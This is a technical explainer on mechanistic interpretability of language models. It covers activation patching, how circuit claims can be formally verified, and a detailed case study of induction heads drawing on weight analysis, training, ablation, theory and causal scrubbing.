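# Circuits in Language Models: From Causal Evidence to Verified Proof

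## What a circuit claim says and what would verify it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the components of a trained neural network produce its output. In language models, researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. Two well-known examples are induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit, which fills in argument names in the documentation of Python functions. Much of the evidence for circuits comes from interventions, in which researchers overwrite some of the model's internal values, let the rest of the computation run, and see how this affects the behaviour.

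Evidence of that kind is causal and can be quite convincing, but verification requires a sound proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, or that an average over the set meets a stated bound. Many circuit claims are too vague to prove this way because they don't specify which inputs they cover or what "removing" the rest of the model means.

### The parts of a transformer

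A transformer, the usual kind of language model, takes text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. At each position, the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps in between in a form that suits reverse engineering. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector, which is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. It is hundreds of numbers long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added.

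Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the stream at each position $j$ up to $i$ by $W_K$ to get a key and by $W_V$ to get a value. The dot product of query and key is an attention score. A softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and a fourth matrix $W_O$ carries the weighted sum of values back into the residual stream:

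$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\big), \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The formula leaves out a constant that real models divide the scores by before the softmax. The four matrices act only in two products. The QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, sets where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, sets what the head writes when it attends there.

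The tutorial *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* uses a model with one head that must output the largest number in a list. The QK circuit should give larger numbers higher attention scores, and the OV circuit should raise the output score of whichever number the head attends to. One can look for both in the weights, without running any input, by multiplying the embedding and output matrices into the two products so that they relate tokens to tokens. In a real language model with a vocabulary of 50,000, the expanded OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect by eye.

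Heads in different layers can also work together through composition, in which a later head uses an earlier head's output to form its queries, keys or values. Composition through queries or keys changes where the later head attends, while composition through values changes what information it moves.

Between their attention layers, most models have MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately. A simple MLP layer computes $W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Many models use a smoother function instead. Because both kinds of function are nonlinear, $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ can't be multiplied into a single matrix, which is a good part of why Elhage and colleagues worked mainly with attention-only models.

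Each time a layer reads from the residual stream, layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division is fixed and can be folded into neighbouring weights. The division depends on the input, and people who explain models tend to ignore it, but anyone who wants to prove something about a model has to account for it.

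An unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final residual stream into scores called logits, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Circuit researchers therefore often measure a logit difference, which is the logit of the correct next token minus the logit of a specific incorrect one.

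The word "circuit" has two senses here. A QK or OV circuit is a matrix product inside one attention head, while a circuit for a behaviour is a collection of components, usually spread over several layers. Below, "circuit" has the second sense unless it follows "QK" or "OV".

### Ablation, patching, and why direction matters

Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, and resampling ablation uses its output on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes mean ablation as slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero is an arbitrary value for a component's output.

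Activation patching is the general technique of copying an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Louvre is in" while overwriting one activation with its saved value. The researcher then measures how far the output has moved from "Paris" toward "Rome". Repeating this for every layer, head and position shows where the difference between the two prompts affects the output.

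Patching finds only the components that handle what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so patching between them won't find the components that handle the language or the request for a location. To find where the model represents the prompt's language, one would patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence.

The clean prompt is the one that shows the behaviour, and the other is the corrupted prompt. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the clean activations they replace are necessary for the behaviour. The two tests can give different results, as a small example adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. Heads A and B both fire on the clean prompt, and neither fires on the corrupted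 one. A later component adds 4 to the logit difference, in one model only if both heads fire (AND) and in another if at least one does (OR).

| Experiment | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A alone (starting from 0) | 0, no effect | 4, restored |
| Noise A alone (starting from 4) | 0, broken | 4, no effect |

Head B gives the same results as head A. A researcher who only denoises would conclude that neither head matters in the AND model, and one who only noises would conclude the same about the OR model. Both structures can occur in real transformers, where a head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND and redundant heads behave like an OR.

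Denoising can also miss the earlier parts of a circuit. A late component's clean activation already reflects the clean information it received from earlier components, so patching in that activation alone can restore the whole behaviour. Path patching helps by changing only what one component receives from another.

The choice of measure can also mislead. Logit difference gives a component that writes a fixed amount into the residual stream roughly the same credit whatever else the model is doing. With probability the credit varies more, because adding 2 to a logit can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But a patch that only damages the model may raise the logit difference, because the corrupted run favours the wrong answer and the damage lowers that answer's logit.

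To test a complete circuit, researchers noise or ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results support claims only about the distribution of prompts used in the experiment. They add that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest sufficient set of components.

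### Six things to settle before a machine can check the claim

Suppose someone claims that twenty particular components of a model recall which city a landmark is in. A program could check this only if the claim specified the object, the domain, the property, what removing a component means, the permitted error and the checker.

The object is the mathematical function the claim is about. It could be the full model, the extracted circuit with the rest of the model held fixed, or an altered model, such as one without layer normalization. A proof about the extracted circuit applies to the full model only if a further proof connects the two. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, make that connection part of the claim. They place a copy of the circuit beside the network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to bound the distance between their outputs.

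The domain is the exact set of inputs the claim covers. A description like "prompts about landmarks" doesn't define a domain unless it specifies which prompts. For a language model, the domain might be a list of 500 prompts or every permitted filling of a template. It might also be a continuous region around some embedding vectors, where most points don't correspond to any text.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form of a property, or specification, as a statement that if the input $x$ lies in a set $\mathcal{X}$, then the output $f(x)$ lies in a set $\mathcal{Y}$. For example, $\mathcal{Y}$ could contain all outputs in which the right city has the highest logit. Other candidate properties are that the circuit's output stays close to the model's, or that average accuracy over the domain exceeds some number. Even "every component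 is needed" is ambiguous. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network that combines its parts by exclusive-or. One part computes the right answer, and two others are identical, so they cancel out. Removing any single part breaks the result, but removing both identical parts does not.

A definition of removal must specify what values replace the removed components, because the circuit can't produce an output without them. Replacing them with zeros, averages or resampled activations gives different functions, and a circuit can be faithful under one choice and fail under another. One option is to fix a single vector of replacement values $\alpha$. A stricter version, which Hadad and colleagues also define, requires the circuit to stay faithful for every set of values the removed components could take across a stated range of inputs.

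The permitted error, $\delta$, says how far the circuit may stray. Write $f_G$ for the full model and $f_C(x \mid \bar{C} = \alpha)$ for the circuit with everything outside it set to $\alpha$. A basic faithfulness claim then reads:

$$\text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}: \quad \big\lVert f_C(x \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x) \big\rVert \le \delta$$

Whether a given $\delta$ is small depends on the model's margin, the amount by which its highest logit exceeds the second highest. If every logit of the circuit is within $\delta$ of the model's, the highest logit can fall by at most $\delta$ and any other can rise by at most $\delta$. So the circuit picks the same token as the model whenever the margin exceeds $2\delta$. Otherwise, the bound doesn't guarantee that they agree.

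That leaves the checker, the procedure that decides whether the statement is true. Checkers differ a great deal in what their approval is worth.

### What each way of checking guarantees

Sampling is the weakest way to check a circuit claim. A researcher draws prompts, runs the experiment and reports an average or a failure rate. If 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the domain show no failure, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of prompts in the domain fail. In a domain of a billion prompts, that could still be about three million failures. The researcher must also assume that the prompts anyone later cares about resemble the ones in the sample. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that every empirical evaluation depends on some such assumption. It grades checking methods from Level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10. Filling a template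 with random words, a common way to build prompts for circuit experiments, is about Level 3. A sound bound on the probability of failure is Level 9.

Exhaustive enumeration tests a claim on every input in the domain instead of a sample of prompts. It always gives an answer, and any failure it finds is a counterexample. On a finite domain, this is logically as strong as any other proof, provided one trusts the code and the arithmetic. But the number of inputs can quickly become too large to run. A template with one slot and 1,000 possible words has 1,000 prompts, and one with three such slots has a billion. Ten unrestricted tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 give about $10^{47}$.

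Sound numerical bounds can cover a whole set of inputs, even an infinite one, in a single computation. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces each number in the network with a range guaranteed to contain it and computes the ranges layer by layer. If the worst end of the output range satisfies the property, the computation yields a certificate, which is a guarantee that the property holds for every input in the stated set.

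The drawback of interval arithmetic is that its bounds can be loose. Suppose two neurons both copy an input $x$ between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The true output is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the neurons as if they varied independently, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. That range is too wide to prove that the output stays between −0.5 and 0.5.

A careful method returns "unknown" at this point. Liu and colleagues define a sound method as one that reports "holds" only when the property does hold, and a complete method as one that never returns "unknown" and never wrongly reports a violation. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. When it returns "unknown", that is not evidence against the property, because the ranges may just be too wide. *FAME* (2026), a paper on formal explanations of neural networks, describes the same "don't know" state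 for over-approximating methods. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines soundness slightly more strictly, requiring that a verifier's counterexamples also be genuine.

Sometimes a proof that fails at first succeeds with more computation. If the input range in the example is split at 0.5, interval arithmetic gives −0.5 to 0.5 on each half, which is enough for the proof. Branch-and-bound methods automate this splitting, but the number of pieces can grow very fast.

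Solver proofs instead search for a violation of the property. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. It typically combines a solver for pure logic with special procedures for arithmetic, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The constraints require the input to lie in the domain, the output to be what the network computes from that input, and the output to violate the property. If no solution exists, the property holds throughout the domain. Otherwise, the solver returns an input that violates it.

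*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a small example in which the function is $f(x) = x$, the domain is all $x$ within 0.1 of 1, and the property is that the output is at least 1. Tests at 1.00, 1.03 and 1.08 would all pass, but a solver can return the counterexample $x = 0.99$.

Solvers can in principle settle the question exactly when the network's components, such as ReLU, and the constraints are all piecewise linear. Softmax attention and layer normalization are not. To prove a claim about a transformer over a range of inputs, one generally has to bound these operations or replace them with simpler ones. With bounds, the solver may return "unknown"; with replacements, the claim is about a modified model.

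All of this assumes that the verifier is correct, but verifiers are large programs that can contain bugs. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) represents all networks up to a size limit with one symbolic network, then uses an SMT solver to check that a certifier's rules are sound for all of them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network that a verifier analyses from the deployed versions that run. Because deployed networks round their calculations, a guarantee proved for exact arithmetic may not hold for them.

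A proof assistant such as Lean reduces what people have to trust. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a complete formal proof against fixed rules. The proof can come from a person, a solver or a language model, and the kernel rejects it if any step is invalid. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check a proof, so nobody has to understand the proof to rely on it. Lean's kernel is bigger than that, but still far smaller than the software that typically searches for proofs. People still have to read the theorem, because the kernel doesn't check whether the theorem uses the model's actual weights and the domain they intended.

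## Induction heads: evidence from weights, training and ablation

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues found and named these heads in two-layer attention-only models, which are small enough to follow the whole computation in the weights. Researchers have since measured the heads during training, removed them, proved theorems about them and tried to replace them with simpler descriptions. The results differ considerably in how strong a claim they support.

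### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Suppose a model has just read the nonsense tokens *vor lat mip sen vor*. The only reason to predict *lat* next is that it followed *vor* the first time, since ordinary statistics about which word follows which don't help with nonsense tokens. Two attention heads in different layers can make this prediction together.

The first-layer head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the previous token and writes a copy of it into the residual stream. The copy occupies different directions from the current token's embedding, so later layers can read the two separately.

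| Position | Token | Copy from the previous-token head | Matches the query *vor*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *vor* | none | no |
| 2 | *lat* | *vor* | yes |
| 3 | *mip* | *lat* | no |
| 4 | *sen* | *mip* | no |
| 5 | *vor* | *sen* | no |

The second-layer head is the induction head. At position 5 it forms its query from the current token, *vor*, and its keys from the copies in the third column. The best match is therefore position 2, one step after the earlier *vor*. The head attends there, and its OV circuit raises the logit of the token at that position, *lat*. Once *lat* is the current token, the same steps lead to *mip*, so the two heads can repeat a long passage one token at a time. When the current token hasn't occurred before, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special start token and have almost no effect.

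In algebra, let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$. If the previous-token head attends only to the position before, and one ignores layer normalization and the other first-layer heads, the residual stream after the first layer is

$$x_j = e_j + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1}$$

The induction head's attention score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} x_j$. Multiplying this out gives four terms, and the induction mechanism depends on this one:

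$$e_i^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1}$$

An induction head compares the current token, at position $i$, with the token at $j-1$ when it scores position $j$. This is composition through keys. In an ordinary one-layer model, the score can depend only on the tokens at $i$ and $j$ and on their positions, so it can't take into account which token is at $j-1$.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of at least one other way to get the same behaviour, in which some heads in GPT-2 use a kind of pointer arithmetic through query composition. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Seeing a head repeat sequences therefore doesn't establish which mechanism it uses.

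### Reading the mechanism from the weights

Elhage and colleagues reverse-engineered one two-layer model in detail. To find which second-layer heads read from which first-layer heads, they multiplied the relevant matrices together and compared the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. For composition through keys, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F}$$

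where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They subtracted the value they would expect from random matrices. Their diagram showed substantial composition of only one kind, through keys, and only with a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token.

That diagram was wrong because of a bug in the team's linear algebra library, and the team later published a corrected version. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head. But two of the induction heads also rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head explanation was incomplete even for the model that inspired it.

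Elhage and colleagues then checked whether the matrices copy tokens and match keys as an induction head should. Expanded to relate tokens to tokens, the OV circuit becomes $W_U W_{OV}^{\text{ind}} W_E$, and each column gives the effect on every logit of attending to one token. If the head copies, attending to a token should raise that token's own logit. The key-matching term expands in the same way, and each token should match itself best. They scored each matrix by how positive its eigenvalues were overall. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the matrix only rescales, and in the OV circuit a positive eigenvalue means that the combination raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. The induction heads all scored close to the maximum on both matrices.

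This is good evidence, but Elhage and colleagues are explicit that it doesn't prove copying. A small example shows why:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $M$ are 1 and 2, both positive, but its first column shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 3. Positive eigenvalues mean copying on average, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there can be many exceptions. One alternative that Elhage and colleagues consider is to measure how often attending to a random token raises its own logit more than any other. Checking this for all 50,000 tokens would be a finite calculation and would give an exact statement about the matrix. A statement about the model would also have to cover layer normalization and everything the other heads add.

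They also tested the behaviour by running the model on random tokens repeated three times. The heads attended where the theory predicted, even though the text was quite unlike anything in training.

### Evidence from training and ablation

Models with MLP layers are much harder to understand from their weights, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Both conditions matter, since in models with more than 16 layers they found a few heads that match prefixes well but have a negative copying score. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that shaped them, also found that a score based on matching alone was worse at identifying the examples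 that promote induction.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, beyond copying, account for most in-context learning, by which they meant that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start. They measured this by subtracting the model's loss at the 50th token from its loss at the 500th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A more negative score means more in-context learning. They studied 34 models and offered six lines of evidence.

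| Line of evidence | Kind | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Correlational | Small and large models, up to 13 billion parameters |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Interventional | Models with one or two layers |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Models with up to six layers |
| Some induction heads also translate or match categories | Examples | A 13-billion-parameter model |
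| The weights show how the heads work | Mechanistic | Small attention-only models |
| Small and large models give similar measurements | Analogy | Extrapolation to large models |

In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the score improved abruptly in the same window. Before this window, the loss fell by less than 0.15 nats between the 50th and 500th tokens of the context. Afterwards it fell by about 0.4 nats, which means the model gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

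Individual predictions changed as one would expect from induction, and some got worse. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model got better at finishing the name "Dursleys" when it had already appeared in the text. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Still, something else could have caused both changes. Models may be learning to compose heads across layers in general at this point, with induction as only one of the results. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility, and they had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model. Oddly, the score also ends up at about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. Large models gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, which the score leaves out because it starts at the 50th.

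To get beyond correlation, they changed the architecture. In what they call a smeared-key model, each head mixes the previous position's key into the current one:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number learned in training and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The change gives a single layer the shifted key that otherwise requires a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they normally lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This makes a shared cause less likely, at least in small models, though larger models could also use other mechanisms.

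The strongest evidence comes from ablation. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. These models' results are fairly easy to interpret because, apart from layer normalization's rescaling, the logits are a sum of one contribution per head plus a direct path from the current token that can't use earlier context. If researchers freeze every attention pattern and remove one head, they subtract exactly the terms that pass through that head's output.

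Freezing the patterns can make a previous-token head look unimportant, though. The head may matter only because it helps form the induction head's keys, and with frozen patterns the induction head keeps attending to the right place even after the previous-token head is removed.

MLP layers make ablations even harder to interpret. Removing a head may push an MLP layer outside its normal range of inputs and do damage unrelated to the head's role, and redundant heads can hide each other's importance. Olsson and colleagues therefore call their ablations only suggestive on whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in models with MLPs. Removing one induction head in a six-layer model had the opposite of the expected effect. In the attention-only models, removing most non-induction heads increased measured in-context learning, apparently because a model that is worse at ordinary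 prediction has more to gain from context.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its full-scale models. It gives examples instead, including an induction head in the 13-billion-parameter model that also helped translate between English, French and German. Another head was tested on lines like "March snake: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pair of categories. These examples make it plausible that a copying mechanism can also handle more abstract tasks, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on it.

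More recent ablations in open models have given mixed results. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models with a billion or more parameters and tested whether the top prediction on synthetic induction sequences was correct. Accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1.00% to zero in OLMo 1B and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE. These drops fit the theory, but the intact models were correct less than 5% of the time. In OLMoE, removing a matched set of random heads also cut accuracy, to 1.30%. The Pythia result is the most convincing, because removing random heads from that model slightly improved accuracy.

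*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with high prefix-matching scores, from 0.869 to 0.978, in all eight small open models it examined. Zeroing the top head's output reduced a synthetic copying score, but zeroing the MLP layer at the same depth reduced it by about as much or more. In Pythia 70M, the reductions were 1.41 for the head and 2.16 for the MLP. A large ablation effect therefore can't by itself single out the head as *the* mechanism. The result also doesn't show that the MLP performs induction, because zeroing a whole MLP layer may damage almost anything the model does.

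Redundancy is another concern. In Pythia 160M, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that some heads' induction scores rose while others dropped, possibly compensating for the loss. The much smaller Pythia 14M did not show this pattern. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), likewise describes the mechanism as more complex in models with more layers and MLPs.

### What one layer can't do and two layers can

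Theory gives a different reason to expect induction heads to span two layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer must be very large to do induction exactly. In their task, the model must output at each position the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank symbol if there was none. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) illustrates the task with the string *baebcabebdea*. The correct output at the final *a* is *b*, which followed the most recent earlier *a*, rather than *e*, which followed the first *a*.

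The theorem applies to a one-layer model with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision. For the model to solve the task on sequences of length $n$, $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of $k$ bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but only Alice can send messages, and she doesn't know which bit he wants. She must send at least $k$ bits, because with fewer, two different lists would produce the same message, and Bob would get a wrong answer for some position where they differ.

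Now interleave Alice's bits with symbols that Bob chooses. He puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is

$$0,\ 1,\ ?,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1,\ ?$$

The correct induction output at the end is the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is exactly the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer model, each head's output there is a weighted average over positions. The unnormalized weight of each position depends on the final token and that position's own token, but on none of the others. The sums therefore split into a part that Alice can compute and a part that Bob can compute. For each head, Alice sends the weighted average of her values and the logarithm of their total weight. This takes at most $Chmp$ bits for all the heads together, where $C$ is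 a constant. Bob adds his part and reads off the answer, so

$$C\,hmp \;\ge\; k = \frac{n-1}{2}$$

The argument fails for two layers. After the first layer, the residual stream at each of Alice's positions can also contain Bob's symbol from the previous position, so the sums no longer split between Alice and Bob.

Two layers are enough. Sanford and colleagues note that when the vocabulary is no larger than $n$, a two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and precision that grows only as $\log n$. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLP layers can implement the basic mechanism. In its construction, the first layer attends by relative position and the second by matching content, the same division that Elhage and colleagues found. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives explicit constructions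 for several variants of the task. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are also enough for heads that match the last $k$ tokens rather than just one, for any $k$.

These are proofs about what an architecture can do. The two-layer results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that any particular trained model has them.

The one-layer result also doesn't rule out induction over the whole context in one-layer models as large as those in Olsson and colleagues' main experiments. These had 12 heads, 768 dimensions and a context of 8,192 tokens. With 16-bit numbers, $hmp$ is about 147,000, while the theorem's lower bound is at most about 4,096, since $C$ is greater than 1. The finding that the trained one-layer model formed no induction heads is experimental and doesn't follow from the theorem.

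Training experiments can link the constructions to learned weights, at least informally. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained a small two-layer model on a synthetic matching task. At step 120, no head had a noticeable previous-token or induction score. By step 200, when the loss dropped, the first-layer heads had become previous-token heads and the second-layer heads had become induction heads. Single-layer models failed the task. A proof about the trained model would still have to start from its actual weights.

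### Testing the explanation by causal scrubbing

Ablation can show that a head matters without showing that the explanation of the head is right. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test the explanation. The method treats a hypothesis as a claim about which activations researchers can replace with activations from other inputs without changing the behaviour. If the hypothesis is that a head uses only the previous token, everything else the head receives should be replaceable. The researcher replaces all of it at once and measures how well the model still performs.

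*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied this to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Heads are numbered by layer and position, counting from zero, as in the docstring circuit, where head 1.4 is an induction head. In the two-layer model, heads 1.5 and 1.6 looked like induction heads and head 0.0 looked like a previous-token head. The tests used web text that ended in one of a selected set of tokens for which induction tends to beat simple word-pair statistics.

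The model's loss on this text was 0.160. When the team gave the two induction heads a different, unrelated text as input, the loss rose to 0.213. They scored each hypothesis by how much of that gap it closed:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

Here $L$ is the loss after replacing everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. A score of 100% means the replacements leave the average loss unchanged.

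The simple hypothesis is the mechanism described above, in which the induction heads' queries and values come only from the token embeddings and their keys come only from the previous-token head. This hypothesis recovered 35%, corresponding to a loss of about 0.194. The team then refined the hypothesis several times.

| Hypothesis | Queries alone | Keys alone | Values alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
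| Simple mechanism | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also run four first-layer heads unaltered for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Use the three-token version, but treat three heads as attending only to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
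| Also allow for cases where the previous-token head behaves atypically | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The refinements revealed much that the simple account omits. Three first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token, so they transform its representation before the induction heads read it. Matches over more than one token also seem to matter. The previous-token head often skips back to the preceding word after an apostrophe that the tokenizer splits in two, and it also behaves unusually after "a" and "an".

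A hypothesis that left the entire model untouched would recover 100% and explain nothing, so a higher score doesn't always mean a more informative one. The version that recovered 91% leaves four heads running as they are, so it specifies less about how they work than the versions that recovered 86% and 89%.

An earlier test gave higher figures for the simple story, but it was a much weaker check of whether that story is complete. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing heads' attention patterns with idealized ones in similar two-layer models. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. This test changes one head's attention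 pattern and leaves the rest of the model intact, whereas the 35% result comes from cutting off every other source of information to the induction heads at once.

Causal scrubbing isn't a proof either. The score is an average over sampled text, with one replacement text for each example, so it sets no limit on how badly the explanation can fail on a particular input. The team also used earlier scores to choose later hypotheses, so the final percentages partly reflect that selection.

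### Induction heads and few-shot learning

In-context learning often means few-shot learning, which is narrower than falling loss. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains several worked examples of a task, and the model has to do the same task on a new item. Olsson and colleagues measured how their ablations affected loss over long texts, so their results don't directly show which heads few-shot learning depends on.

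To complete the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" with "Lima", the model has to pick up the relation between countries and capitals and apply it. Literal copying can reproduce the punctuation but can't supply "Lima", which isn't in the prompt.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for heads that carry this kind of information by using interventions to find those with the largest causal effect on few-shot answers. Adding up these heads' typical outputs for a task gives a function vector. Inserting that vector into an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task. The heads are now known as function-vector heads.

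On few-shot prompts, these heads attend most strongly to the answers in the worked examples, which resembles induction. But several of the high-effect heads in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J show no induction pattern on repeated random tokens, so they aren't induction heads by Olsson and colleagues' definition. The study concludes that both induction heads and other heads help form function vectors.

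*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in GPT-2 models and in Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It found that they are distinct mechanisms, but that heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated. If a researcher removes the top induction heads and few-shot accuracy drops, some of the drop may therefore come from removing heads that also score highly as function-vector heads. A fair comparison has to remove heads of one kind while keeping those that rank high on both scores.

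Having stronger induction heads doesn't clearly predict a larger benefit from context. Across eight small models, *Reading Without a Reader* found a correlation of 0.57 between the highest induction score and the gain from context, but it wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.139$), and eight models are too few to say much. The case for induction heads is strong for literal repetition in small models, but considerably weaker for few-shot tasks because heads outside the definition can also have large causal effects.

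### The induction claim as inequalities

To make the claim checkable, we have to replace "attends to the right token and copies it" with numbers that hold for every input in a domain. For example, the domain could be all 1,024-token sequences whose last token occurred exactly once before. The target is the position just after that earlier occurrence, and the claim is that the model scores the token there above a specified wrong token.

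The token must have occurred only once before. If it occurred twice, followed by different tokens, both positions match equally well and the head may split its attention between them. Sanford and colleagues' definition uses the most recent match, but a trained head isn't guaranteed to do the same.

Start with attention. Suppose the target's attention score beats each of the other $n-1$ keys by at least $D$. After the softmax, each of the others has at most $e^{-D}$ times the target's weight, so the target's weight $a$ satisfies

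$$a \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-D}}$$

With $n = 1024$ and $D = 10$, this gives $a \ge 0.956$. Next, suppose that fully attending to the target would add at least $g$ to the logit difference, and fully attending to any other position would subtract at most $c$. The head's contribution is then at least

$$a\,g - (1-a)\,c$$

With $g = 8$ and $c = 12$, that is about 7.1. The rest of the model also contributes a total of $R$, positive or negative, to the logit difference. If $R > -7.1$ on every sequence in the domain, the right token is guaranteed to have a higher logit than the wrong one. To show that the right token is the model's top prediction, the same has to hold against every other token in the vocabulary.

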